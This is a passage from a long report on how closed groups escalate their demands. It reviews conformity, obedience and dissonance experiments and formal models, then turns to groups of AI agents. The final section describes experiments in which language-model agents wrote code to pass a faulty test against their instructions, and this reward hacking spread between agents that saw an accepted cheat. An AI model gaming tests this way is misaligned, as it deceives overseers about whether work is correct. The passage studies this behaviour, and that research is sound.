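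But everyone in the sample already regarded their group as a cult, so the scores could not show how such groups differ from ordinary ones. Omar Saldaña and colleagues partly corrected this in *Group Psychological Abuse and Psychopathological Symptoms* (2018), an online survey of 794 former members of many kinds of groups. Of these, 499 had experienced psychological abuse in their group and 295 had not. People with higher abuse scores tended to report more distress. The abuse may well have caused the distress, but people who are unhappy now may also remember the past more negatively, and a single questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations.

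How people left, and whom they met afterwards, also affects what they say. In 1981 Trudy Solomon published a survey of 100 former members of the Unification Church. They were more likely to say that the church had brainwashed them if they had been in contact with the anti-cult movement, especially through "deprogramming", in which relatives paid someone to argue a member out of the faith. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three controversial groups voluntarily. About two-thirds felt wiser for the experience, and only nine per cent felt duped or brainwashed.

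Angry former members may still be right. Families were more likely to pay for a deprogrammer if they thought a group was doing serious harm, so the people in Solomon's survey may have had worse experiences. They may also have needed outside help to see what had happened to them. Emiko Watanabe, for example, learned of Aum's murders only after she escaped. Deborah Layton and Yolanda Crawford, both hostile former members of Peoples Temple, were right about the suicide drills.

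Their reports were also specific. Layton and Crawford described events that an investigator could have checked in 1978, whereas "I was brainwashed" and "I am wiser for it" are judgments that people reach later, with help from the people around them. Former members are therefore better witnesses to what a group demanded, and in what order, than to why they agreed. Even observers who were present have trouble explaining that, as Riecken showed when he asked Charles Laughead for reassurance and then recorded the answer as data.

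## Laboratory experiments on gradual commitment, obedience and dissent

Charles Laughead lost his job over a prophecy and went on believing, but Riecken's notes cannot show whether the loss strengthened his belief or whether he had always believed more than most. To separate the two, a researcher has to choose at random who makes a sacrifice. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, and writers on cults have borrowed heavily from them. Many of the famous experiments were small, and later psychologists have repeated several with mixed results.

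### Small requests before large ones

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on Californian householders. In the first, a caller asked women a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked if five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of women he had never called before. In the second experiment, two weeks after people had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving, an experimenter asked them to put a huge, ugly one on their front lawn. About 76 per cent agreed, compared with 17 per cent of those who had received no earlier request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps.

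Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and it has turned out much smaller on average. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), puts the correlation at 0.17 even under the best conditions, roughly equivalent to 58 per cent of people agreeing instead of 42. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct repeat of the original experiment in Ukraine and Poland. In 2003 the small request increased agreement only in Ukraine, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country.

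In the meta-analysis, the technique worked only for requests that served a good cause, and the time between the two requests made no difference. Both findings matter for closed groups because leaders of high-demand groups nearly always present their demands as serving a good cause, and they can wait months between one demand and the next.

But these experiments involved only two requests, whereas a member of Peoples Temple faced hundreds. Suppose that a group makes ten requests in a row, that anyone who refuses leaves, and that the foot-in-the-door effect raises the chance of agreement to each request from 42 to 58 per cent. About four people in a thousand would then grant all ten, compared with fewer than two in ten thousand without the effect. That is about 25 times as many people, but almost everybody would still have left. The effect alone therefore explains how a large movement could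 produce a few extremists better than it explains how most of a settlement could comply, which also requires that leaving be hard.

### The price of getting in

Suffering to join a group may make people value it more, an effect called effort justification. But harsh entry requirements also deter people who are not very keen, so those who join would be devoted even if the suffering had no effect. Aronson and Mills avoided this problem in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959) by randomly assigning 63 college women to a severe initiation, a mild one or none. All the women had volunteered to discuss the psychology of sex. Those in the severe group read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the male experimenter, while those in the mild group read out five tamer words.

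Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group. She was hearing a recording of three students mumbling about the mating behaviour of animals. Aronson and Mills had made the discussion as dull as they could. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The average rating was 11.5 after the severe initiation, 10.1 after the mild one and 9.8 after none.

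Later experimenters have mostly found something similar, though not under all conditions. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson tried to rule out other explanations, such as that the explicit passages had aroused the women's interest. They used electric shocks instead, and stronger shocks raised the ratings only among women who believed the shocks were an entrance test. In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do*, Kamau repeated the experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of severity depended on whether they also received a reward for completing the task.

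The samples are small, and the women rated a group they had known for minutes. The experiment shows a change in liking, not in obedience, because nobody asked the women to do anything for the group. High-demand groups also did not always begin with an ordeal. People joined Heaven's Gate after a few hours' contact, and Peoples Temple welcomed newcomers with free meals. If effort justification worked in these groups, it probably did so later, when members had been through years of exhausting work and criticism and had to decide whether it had been worthwhile.

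### Throwing good money after bad

In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first investment themselves, while others read that a predecessor had made it. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9.4 million from students whose predecessor had picked it. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing course to justify their own decision.

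The evidence for escalation of commitment has weakened. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a failed attempt to repeat Staw's experiment with 365 people, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022 under *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings.

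Staw's claim covers only people who feel responsible for the original choice, so it is narrower than commitment escalation as this report uses the term. Researchers have studied the broader idea that people continue because they have already spent time or money much more, and on balance their findings support it. If Staw was right, the effect should be strongest in leaders. Jones chose to move to Guyana and Asahara chose to stand for parliament, whereas most of their followers were acting on decisions they had not made.

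### Arguing for something you oppose

The best-known experiments on cognitive dissonance use "induced compliance", in which the experimenter gets people to say something they disagree with and then checks whether their opinion has changed. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a very boring task was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who had lied for $1 felt uncomfortable and eased the discomfort by deciding the task had not been so bad.

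Later researchers varied participants' freedom to refuse instead of their pay. People who could have refused to write an essay against their own views can't blame an order for it, so they should change their minds more than people who were ordered to write one. If this is true, a leader can produce deeper conviction by asking than by ordering. Applewhite's habit of telling members to decide for themselves would then have strengthened their beliefs and spared him the need for force.

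Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and analysed the answers of 3,822. In most laboratories, students heard that their university might raise tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the increase. A second group wrote such arguments after an experimenter reminded them that the choice was "completely up to you". A third group suggested other topics for the university to look into.

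| Average score | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to | Wrote about other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Rise in support since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Writing the arguments changed what students believed afterwards by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary), compared with writing about other topics. Reminding students that they could refuse made no difference to their beliefs, but it did affect their behaviour. Of those reminded, 11 per cent refused or broke the instructions, compared with 6 per cent of those who were simply told to write.

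The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues chose as their model had ten people in each group and an effect more than five times the usual size in social psychology. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per group. The researchers in these experiments never registered their analysis before collecting the data, a step that would have stopped them from choosing whichever analysis gave the best result. The thousands of experiments that defenders of the theory cite may therefore be weaker support than their number suggests.

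Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones object that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier experiments had the same problem to a greater degree and still counted as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer shifted more. But students with strong opinions may have felt less free and also been less likely to shift, so this does not show that feeling free caused the shift.

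In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the effect of the essay itself tends to support the core of dissonance theory. A simpler explanation is that students who spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees found some of them convincing. The students who argued for the policy did feel more conflicted than the others, as the theory predicts. However, the more conflicted they felt, the less they supported the policy afterwards, so the data do not show that discomfort changed anyone's mind. Those who hated the idea most may also have found the essay hardest.

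Sleegers and colleagues tested only one of the procedures used to study cognitive dissonance, so they do not claim to have disproved the theory. They still found that people who argued for a position moved slightly towards it, whether or not they had a choice. If that carries over to closed groups, the confessions that Peoples Temple demanded could have influenced the people who wrote them, even though they wrote under pressure. But after writing one essay, the students still strongly opposed the policy, just as most of Lifton's prisoners kept their own views while saying what their captors wanted.

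### Milgram's thirty switches

At Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to help with what he said was research on memory. Each volunteer was to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time. The thirty switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The other man was an actor and received no shocks, but he complained and demanded to be let out. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men went on to the last switch. In 2014, Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 versions and found that 44 per cent of 740 people went on to the last switch.

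Writers on cults often point to the graded steps, arguing that someone who has just given 285 volts can hardly refuse to give 300 without admitting that the last shock was wrong. The example of the twelve people in the house uses the same reasoning, but Milgram's main versions all used the same steps, so they cannot show how much the steps mattered. The points at which people stopped provide some evidence. Dominic Packer found in 2008 that volunteers were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the actor first demanded to be released, even though that switch was only 15 volts above the previous one, like all the others. The volunteers evidently noticed when a willing partner became an unwilling one, so they were not judging each shock only against the last. Asahara's doctrine of *poa* hid that kind of change by presenting the victim as someone who benefited.

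The authority figure clearly mattered. When Milgram let volunteers choose the shock level themselves, nearly all kept it low. The gradual scale of shocks did not lead them to escalate unless someone asked for the next step.

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific cause, not because they blindly obeyed orders, and that they stopped when they identified more with the man in pain. In a 2012 study, people read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and judged which man a volunteer would identify with. Their judgments matched the actual rates of obedience fairly well. Reicher and Haslam also point to a partial replication by Jerry Burger, published in 2009, in which nobody carried on after hearing "You have no other choice". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because volunteers heard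 that order only after resisting three milder ones.

Their interpretation fits Tomomasa Nakagawa, who was elated when Asahara chose him to kill. It fits Milgram's volunteers less well, because many of them sweated, trembled and begged to stop. Only a little over half later said they had fully believed the shocks were real, so the headline obedience rate probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

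Burger ended his version of Milgram's obedience experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 28 of 40 people were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 in the Milgram version he copied. Milgram's result has therefore held up reasonably well, at least up to 150 volts.

### Punishing people for agreeing with you

In 2009, Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy studied why people would enforce a norm they privately doubt. They gave 52 students three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two held the same wine, and the third held that wine mixed with vinegar. Each student saw ratings from four computer-simulated tasters, who praised one of the identical wines and rated the other below the one with vinegar. After the student gave a rating, a fifth simulated taster said that the two identical wines were equally good.

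The two wines were identical, but about half the students rated one below the other, as the group had. Everyone then graded the other tasters' skill. When the grades were public, students who had conformed to the group gave the honest taster lower marks than the other tasters. Conformers who graded in secret gave the honest taster higher marks. Students who had resisted the group preferred the honest taster in both cases. The most likely explanation is that the conformers were trying to look sincere.

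A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a passage of deliberate nonsense that supposedly came from a Harvard philosopher. Students gave it about a C-minus in private and a B-minus after four others had praised it. Again, those who had gone along with the praise judged the dissenter more harshly in public. In a pilot test, however, students would not agree when the simulated group praised the vinegar. Mild pressure like this may work only when people are a little unsure of their own judgment.

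Willer and colleagues also found that onlookers took enforcers to be sincere. This would make an unpopular norm look popular, since each person who punishes a dissenter convinces others that the support is real. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (2017), Kim and Zuckerman Sivan objected that onlookers are often quick to suspect that enforcers are insincere. They distinguish between people who are asked for their opinion of a dissenter and people who attack one unprompted. The wine tasters had all been asked. Members of Peoples Temple were also asked when the congregation voted on punishments, so a vote for a beating gave the others little evidence of who really approved. At the last meeting in Jonestown, however, several people attacked Christine Miller without being asked, which the wine experiment does not explain as well.

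### One ally or two

In the 1950s Solomon Asch had groups of students say aloud which of three lines matched another in length. All but one student in each group were his helpers, and on some rounds the helpers all gave the same wrong answer. On those rounds, the real subject agreed with them about a third of the time, although people hardly ever made mistakes when they judged the lines alone. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the basic experiment in Switzerland in 2023 and again found an error rate of about a third.

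In Asch's experiments, subjects made only about a quarter as many errors when one helper gave the right answer. Even a helper who gave a different wrong answer from the majority made subjects more independent. When an ally who had been giving the right answer began to side with the majority halfway through, errors jumped back up. They rose less when he left the room, saying he had an appointment. An ally who gives in therefore seems to harm dissent more than one who leaves. Leaders of closed groups may gain more by getting doubters to recant in public than by expelling them.

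Milgram found a similar effect when the pressure came from an authority. In one version the volunteer worked alongside two other "teachers", both actors. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the basic version.

But one ally may not be enough. In Burger's replication, 30 volunteers first watched someone refuse to continue at 90 volts. Of these, 19 were still ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 28 of the 40 who had seen nobody refuse, and the difference was not statistically significant. The refuser quit before the man receiving the shocks had protested much, so volunteers may have thought the refuser oversensitive. It may also take more support to defy an authority than to disagree with other students about the length of a line, and at Jonestown Miller faced both an authority and a crowd.

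Milgram thought the two refusals worked partly because the volunteer saw that the people who refused faced little consequence and just sat down elsewhere in the room. A leader can easily remove that condition, as Taguchi's murder and the Jonestown rehearsals showed. Seeing the group punish a dissenter may frighten people more than seeing no dissent at all.

### What an hour with strangers can show

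Milgram's volunteers had known the experimenter for minutes and went home the same day, whereas Edith Roller had known Jones for years and could not easily leave. Since people deny what they can see to please strangers they will never meet again, the pressure from friends, relatives and a leader they love is probably much stronger. Some experiments could also exaggerate how readily people comply, because volunteers in a strange situation have little time to think and nobody to consult. The disciples who killed the Sakamotos had at least a day to reconsider, and members of Heaven's Gate had over two years between Applewhite's first mention of suicide and their deaths.

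An hour-long experiment is also too short to show whether small changes add up. Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions within minutes of the essay. A weekly confession might move someone a little further each time, or the shift might fade between meetings, and over ten years these would lead to very different outcomes. The experiments also average over whoever signed up, whereas years of departures have narrowed the membership of many closed groups.

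The findings about how people act in front of others have held up best. The evidence that people talk themselves into believing is weaker, especially for Staw's executives and the role of free choice. If closed groups work the same way, many members may comply with a norm because everyone else seems to accept it, and their compliance could collapse once a few of them disagree without being punished. The Democratic Workers Party ended in roughly this way.

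## Models of how a group's norm can move further than its members intended

A formal model can show whether small shifts in a group's norm would add up over many years. The modeler writes a rule for how people respond to each other, applies it repeatedly, and sees where the group ends up.

### Selection by departure

Suppose that ten people form a group and that each prefers a different level of severity, from 1 to 10. The norm is the average of their preferences, 5.5. Members tolerate a norm that is more severe than they prefer, but leave if it exceeds their preference by more than 3. The people who prefer 1 and 2 leave, which raises the average to 6.5. The person who prefers 3 tolerated the original norm but is now 3.5 below it, so they leave too, and the average rises to 7. The person who prefers 4 is exactly 3 below the norm and stays, so the process stops. The norm has risen by 1.5 without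 anyone changing their preference.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compared this process to a way of cooling trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape, each taking more than the average energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls. He acknowledged that others might have had the idea before him, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credits an earlier book by Russell Hardin.

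To explain why cults often seem to become more fanatical after a prophecy fails, Yudkowsky used *When Prophecy Fails*, in which one member walks out as soon as the flying saucer fails to land. That example now looks weak, since Dorothy Martin's group scattered within weeks, but the arithmetic does not depend on it. Yudkowsky also described a mailing list he belonged to, where a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left.

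He adds an effect missing from the ten-person example. Once the moderates have gone, those who remain hear fewer objections and may encourage each other, so individuals can become more extreme as well. He therefore advises groups to be slow to expel dissenters. He thinks even someone who disagrees with everything can be useful, because people with milder objections then stand out less. Asch's findings about allies give this some support.

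The result in the ten-person example depends on who leaves. If members who find the group too lax leave as readily as those who find it too strict, the people who prefer 1, 2, 9 and 10 all go in the first round, and the norm stays at 5.5. Heaven's Gate lost some newcomers who found it too lax because they wanted to board a spaceship immediately. Even when only the less strict members leave, the norm cannot pass what the most severe member wanted in the first place. If everyone more than 1 below the norm leaves, for example, it climbs to 9 and only three people remain.

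Selection by departure therefore fits the stricter life that Heaven's Gate adopted in 1976, but not the later suicides, which apparently no member wanted in 1976.

The mechanism also works only if members can leave. Otherwise, the average of the ten people stays at 5.5. The suicide rehearsals at Jonestown took place after members could no longer leave, so something else must have changed the people who were already there.

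### A leader who stays one step ahead

A simple equation illustrates how a leader could shift the norm of a group that nobody leaves. It is not fitted to data, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Let x be the group's norm and O the standard of the society outside, both measured in steps of severity. The leader always asks for one step more than the present norm. In each round, members go a fraction a of the way towards the leader. Since the leader is always exactly one step away, this adds a to the norm. Members also go a fraction b of the way back towards the outside standard. In each round, then:

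change in x = a − b(x − O)

The leader's pull is constant, while the pull of outside views grows as the norm moves away from them. The two pulls balance when b(x − O) equals a, so the norm settles at O + a/b. The table shows the norm's distance from the outside standard when a is 0.2 and the group starts at that standard.

| | b = 0.05 | b = 0.01 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 rounds | 1.6 steps | 1.9 steps | 2 steps |
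| After 50 rounds | 3.7 steps | 7.9 steps | 10 steps |
| After 200 rounds | 4.0 steps | 17.3 steps | 40 steps |
| Settles at | 4 steps | 20 steps | Never settles |

After ten rounds the three groups look much the same, so an observer could not tell from the early demands which group would stop. Even a very small weight on outside views eventually stops the norm from moving. Giving the leader more weight is less dangerous than removing outside views altogether, because doubling a only doubles the distance at which the norm settles.

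The result also depends on the leader's position changing. If the leader instead stays ten steps from the outside standard, the norm settles at 8 steps when b is 0.05 and at 10 when b is 0, so cutting off outside views makes little difference.

*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) simulates a leader with a fixed position among fifty ordinary people, whose opinions start spread between 0 and 1. In each round, each ordinary person adopts the average of all the opinions close enough to their own to seem reasonable. The leader stays at 0.9 and counts as several people in that average; a more charismatic leader counts as more people. Within certain ranges, fewer people end up at 0.9 when the leader is more charismatic. This is probably because a strong leader pulls nearby people up so quickly that their opinions become too distant to influence people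 further down, who might otherwise have followed them.

Hegselmann called these results preliminary because he had tried only one evenly spaced set of starting opinions. If they hold up, a leader who wants to shift everyone's opinion should not get too far ahead of the group. Bautista's *Opinion Dynamics with Manipulative Agents* (2025) simulates agents who deliberately do this, shifting their stated opinions gradually to keep their influence over people who already rely on them.

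The equation fits Peoples Temple fairly well, since its members came to accept suicide through many smaller steps over five years. A larger b could also help explain why almost no members in Georgetown and San Francisco, where they lived among other people, obeyed Jones's final order.

The equation fits Aum poorly because its steps stay equal or shrink, whereas Aum's leaders went from a single murder to a plan for mass murder in fourteen months. A version in which the leader moved further ahead of the group after each success would fit better, but a fit achieved by adjusting the equation afterward would be weak evidence for it.

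Members of Heaven's Gate worked for outside clients and could follow the news, so they did hear outside opinions. If b was close to zero there, it was because they gave those opinions little or no weight. Counting a group's newspapers or phone lines would therefore be a poor way to measure b.

### Enforcement cascades

The equation treats members as if they all moved together, so it leaves out what they do to each other. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, asked why people would enforce a norm they secretly wish would go away. They answered that people who obey only to fit in worry that others will see through them. Punishing someone else is an easy way to look sincere, as Willer and Macy later found when students marked down an honest wine taster.

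The simulation puts 1,000 people on a grid, where each sees only eight neighbours. Five are true believers, who always obey the norm and press others to obey it whenever more than one neighbour is breaking it. The other 995 privately oppose the norm, with convictions that range from almost 0 to 0.38. The pressure on an opponent is the share of neighbours pressing for the norm minus the share pressing against it. An opponent obeys if the pressure is greater than their conviction. To start pressing others as well, an opponent needs an extra 0.125 of pressure, equivalent to one more neighbour out of eight. At the start, everyone acts on their real beliefs and nobody presses anyone.

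If three of the believers live side by side, an opponent next to all three feels a pressure of three eighths, or 0.375. That is enough to turn anyone with a conviction below 0.25, about two-thirds of the opponents, into an enforcer. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on people further out, and the norm spreads across the grid. Once everyone around the believers obeys, the believers stop enforcing the norm, and the people who oppose it keep it going.

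If the five believers are far apart, the norm does not spread, because one believer exerts a pressure of only 0.125, too little to make anyone an enforcer. The norm also fails to spread if everyone can see everyone else, because five people in a thousand exert hardly any pressure. Believers would then need to make up about a third of the population for it to spread.

In the simulation by Centola and colleagues, adding as many unshakeable opponents as there were believers did not stop the norm from spreading, whereas in Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, one laughing child ends the pretence. Replacing more than about one in a hundred local ties with random ones, which connected distant parts of the grid, limited the norm's spread, and replacing more than one in ten prevented it. People with distant contacts could see that the norm was less popular than it looked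 locally. Neighbours also had fewer contacts in common, so the pressure on any one person was weaker.

These ties were between members. A leader could therefore gain both by cutting members off from the outside world and by keeping them from learning about each other, as the rule of silence at Kanungu would have done.

Jonestown is harder to explain with the simulation, because the whole settlement met in one pavilion, and a handful of fanatics should have failed to shift the norm in a group that large. But the practice of demanding a willingness to die may have begun in the Planning Commission, where a few believers would have made up a much larger share of the group. The simulation also has no leader, whereas Jones had far more influence than a single neighbour.

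Centola and colleagues mention evidence against their own assumption that a narrow circle misleads people. In five vegetarian housing cooperatives that James Kitts studied in 2003, students overestimated support for the dietary rules, but those with close local friendships judged it more accurately because friends admitted to each other that they broke the rules. Friends can correct a false impression only if it is safe to confess, and in Peoples Temple members informed on each other.

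In another version of their model, Centola and colleagues let people who had enforced the norm for a long time come to believe in it. This eventually weakened the norm, although one would expect it to make the norm permanent. By step 80 of the simulation, nearly everyone was enforcing the norm. The people with the weakest convictions then began to convert. Once they sincerely believed in the norm, they no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressing their neighbours. The pressure on the remaining opponents fell, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to obey.

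This collapse depends on the assumption that converts hold their new belief weakly and leave others alone. The veterans of Heaven's Gate seem to have believed sincerely, yet they kept correcting each other's lapses for years. The simulation also covers only one norm, which people either obey or break. It explains how a demand that almost nobody likes can take hold, but not why a harsher one follows.

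### Costly demands

Everyone in the simulation except the few believers would be better off without the norm. By contrast, the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and stigma* (1992) that members can benefit from rules that look pointless or harmful. He treats a religion as a club whose members produce something together, such as moving worship services or help in hard times. Members share the benefits however little they contribute, so half-hearted members benefit from the others' effort. A ban on alcohol or a strange way of dressing makes life outside the group less attractive. Half-hearted members then leave or stay away, while the others put more into the group and get more out of it. The same reasoning can apply to fraternities, communes and political parties.

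Dean Kelley, who introduced the term "high demand movements", had thought that a stricter church is always a stronger one. Iannaccone disagreed. In his account each extra rule brings less benefit than the one before, and beyond some point it costs members more than they gain. Chen, McBride and Short (2019), in *Dynamics of Religious Group Growth and Survival*, give a formula for that point. Let λ be the share of their time that members must give, and r the value of their time outside. If all members are alike, each gets:

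benefit = √λ + r(1 − λ)

The demand that benefits a member most is 1/(4r²) of their time, or all of it if r is below one half. When r is 1, a group that asks for a quarter of a member's time gives them a benefit of 1.25, compared with 1 outside the group. The benefit falls to about 1.12 if the group asks for three-quarters, and to 1 if it asks for everything. Someone with a better life outside, for whom r is 1.5, would prefer to give 11 per cent and would do better to leave if the group asked for more than 44 per cent. A demand for half of members' time therefore screens out people whose r is 1.5 and keeps those whose r is 1.

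A group that followed this logic would raise its demands to the best level and stop. Many strict groups, such as the Hutterites, seem to stop. When Chen and colleagues added births, deaths and movement between groups to the model, very strict groups died out unless they had many children and kept them as members.

In *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, Ferguson (2014) used a 2000 survey of American Protestant congregations to look for the point at which strictness stops helping churches grow. Prohibitions were associated with growth only where they matched the preferences of people likely to join. For example, liberal Protestants objected to alcohol no more than people with no religion did, so a liberal church had little to gain by banning it. This supports the idea that strictness stops helping at some point, but it is weaker evidence that too much strictness does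 harm, and none of these churches made demands comparable to Jones's.

The best level of demand can also rise. If r falls from 1 to 0.6, the best demand rises from 25 to 69 per cent of a member's time, and at 0.5 it reaches 100 per cent. Members who have given up their savings, jobs and outside friends have less to go back to, so their r is lower than when they joined. Accepting a demand that would have driven them away in their first week may now be their best choice, and meeting it lowers r again. By Iannaccone's reasoning, demands can then escalate even though members choose sensibly at every step.

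Carvalho and Sacks (2023), in *Radicalisation*, describe two other ways strictness can keep rising. In their model, an organisation tries to maximise participation over many generations. If it makes heavy demands, moderates stay out and its membership shrinks. But members' children then have only radicals in the group to learn from, and they have less contact with schools and state media, which teach moderation. When they grow up, they influence people outside the group, so the group becomes larger and more extreme. This requires parents who care strongly that their children share their outlook, and usually a fair number of radicals at the start. Strictness can also rise through discrimination. If the public treats everyone of the same religion or background as an extremist, life outside the group gets worse even for moderates, and the organisation can demand more.

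The model fits mass movements such as the Muslim Brotherhood, which Carvalho and Sacks discuss at length, better than it fits closed communes. Mackenzie's followers did keep their children out of school, but each round of the model lasts a generation, and Peoples Temple existed for less than 25 years. Heaven's Gate was celibate and never grew back to its early size.

Iannaccone's limit on strictness works only if dissatisfied members can leave. At Jonestown they could not, so Jones could demand far more than they would have chosen and still keep them. Freedom to leave makes a group more severe when its moderates go, but it also restrains the leader, who loses members by asking for too much. It did not save the members of Heaven's Gate, who expected their reward at the Next Level. For someone who believes that, time on Earth is worth almost nothing, so Iannaccone's formula sets no limit on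 what a group can ask.

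## Groups of AI agents: experiments and incidents

AI agents can give reasons for or against a norm, unlike the simulated people in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, who can only obey or break it and press their neighbours to do the same. An AI agent is a program that can run code and send messages as well as answer questions. It is built around a language model, which is software that has learned to reason from an enormous amount of human writing. Agents read and write far faster than people, and companies and researchers now run them in groups of hundreds whose members deal almost entirely with each other.

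Groups of AI agents are weak evidence about people, partly because agents have no families or savings. Most of these groups consist of copies of a single model, so agreement among a hundred agents may be one judgement repeated a hundred times. Companies also train models to satisfy whoever gives them a task. Most agents forget everything when a session ends, and few have any way to leave their group.

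### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating passes between AI agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and check its code against a set of tests. One test contained a mistake, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the mistake, but the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

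Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating could also start without a planted example. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the check would accept any code that passed the tests.

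The table shows the share of agents that cheated, for each of three OpenAI models. The first figure for GPT-5.6 Luna is high, probably because these agents had also read that sentence.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so the right training can evidently outweigh a teammate's example.

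Many agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that it had been rejected. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They may have done so because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Some of what looks like a norm spreading may therefore be agents learning a useful trick. But agents copied the same cheat more often when the record listed it as accepted, so the label also mattered.

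Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When a teammate had cheated but nobody had labelled the cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and a second cut it to two. Once the record listed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. An ally also helps people resist a majority in laboratory experiments, but agents in the last case had something like an official ruling against them.

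Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating reached slightly more agents when links were random than when neighbouring agents had neighbours in common, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference. In the simulation by Centola and colleagues, random links instead stopped an unpopular norm from spreading. A possible explanation is that agents need to see a trick only once to copy it, while people need pressure from several neighbours before they enforce a rule they dislike.

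The agents had only one forbidden thing to do, and the cheating spread to more of them without escalating. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Among agents who continued in the same conversation, however, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

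The cheating also did not need a leader to spread. When the cheater sent the team a message recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents copied it, and 54 did when there was no message.

### Majorities that outlast their cause

Ashery and colleagues, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), had language models play a "naming game" in which pairs of agents tried to pick the same name for something, using what they remembered of earlier rounds with other partners. The whole population settled on one name without a leader, and no agent could see the group as a whole. The populations also favoured some names more strongly than individual agents did. A committed minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention if it was large enough. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group.

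Changing a name costs an agent nothing, so the naming game tells us little about demands that members would rather refuse. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, came closer by using opinions that models already lean towards or against. They told one agent at a time what all the others thought about a question with two possible answers, A and B, and asked for its own view. Let m be the lead of A over B, from −1 if everyone backs B to 1 if everyone backs A. For nearly all of the nine models and hundred questions, the chance that an agent chose A fitted one formula:

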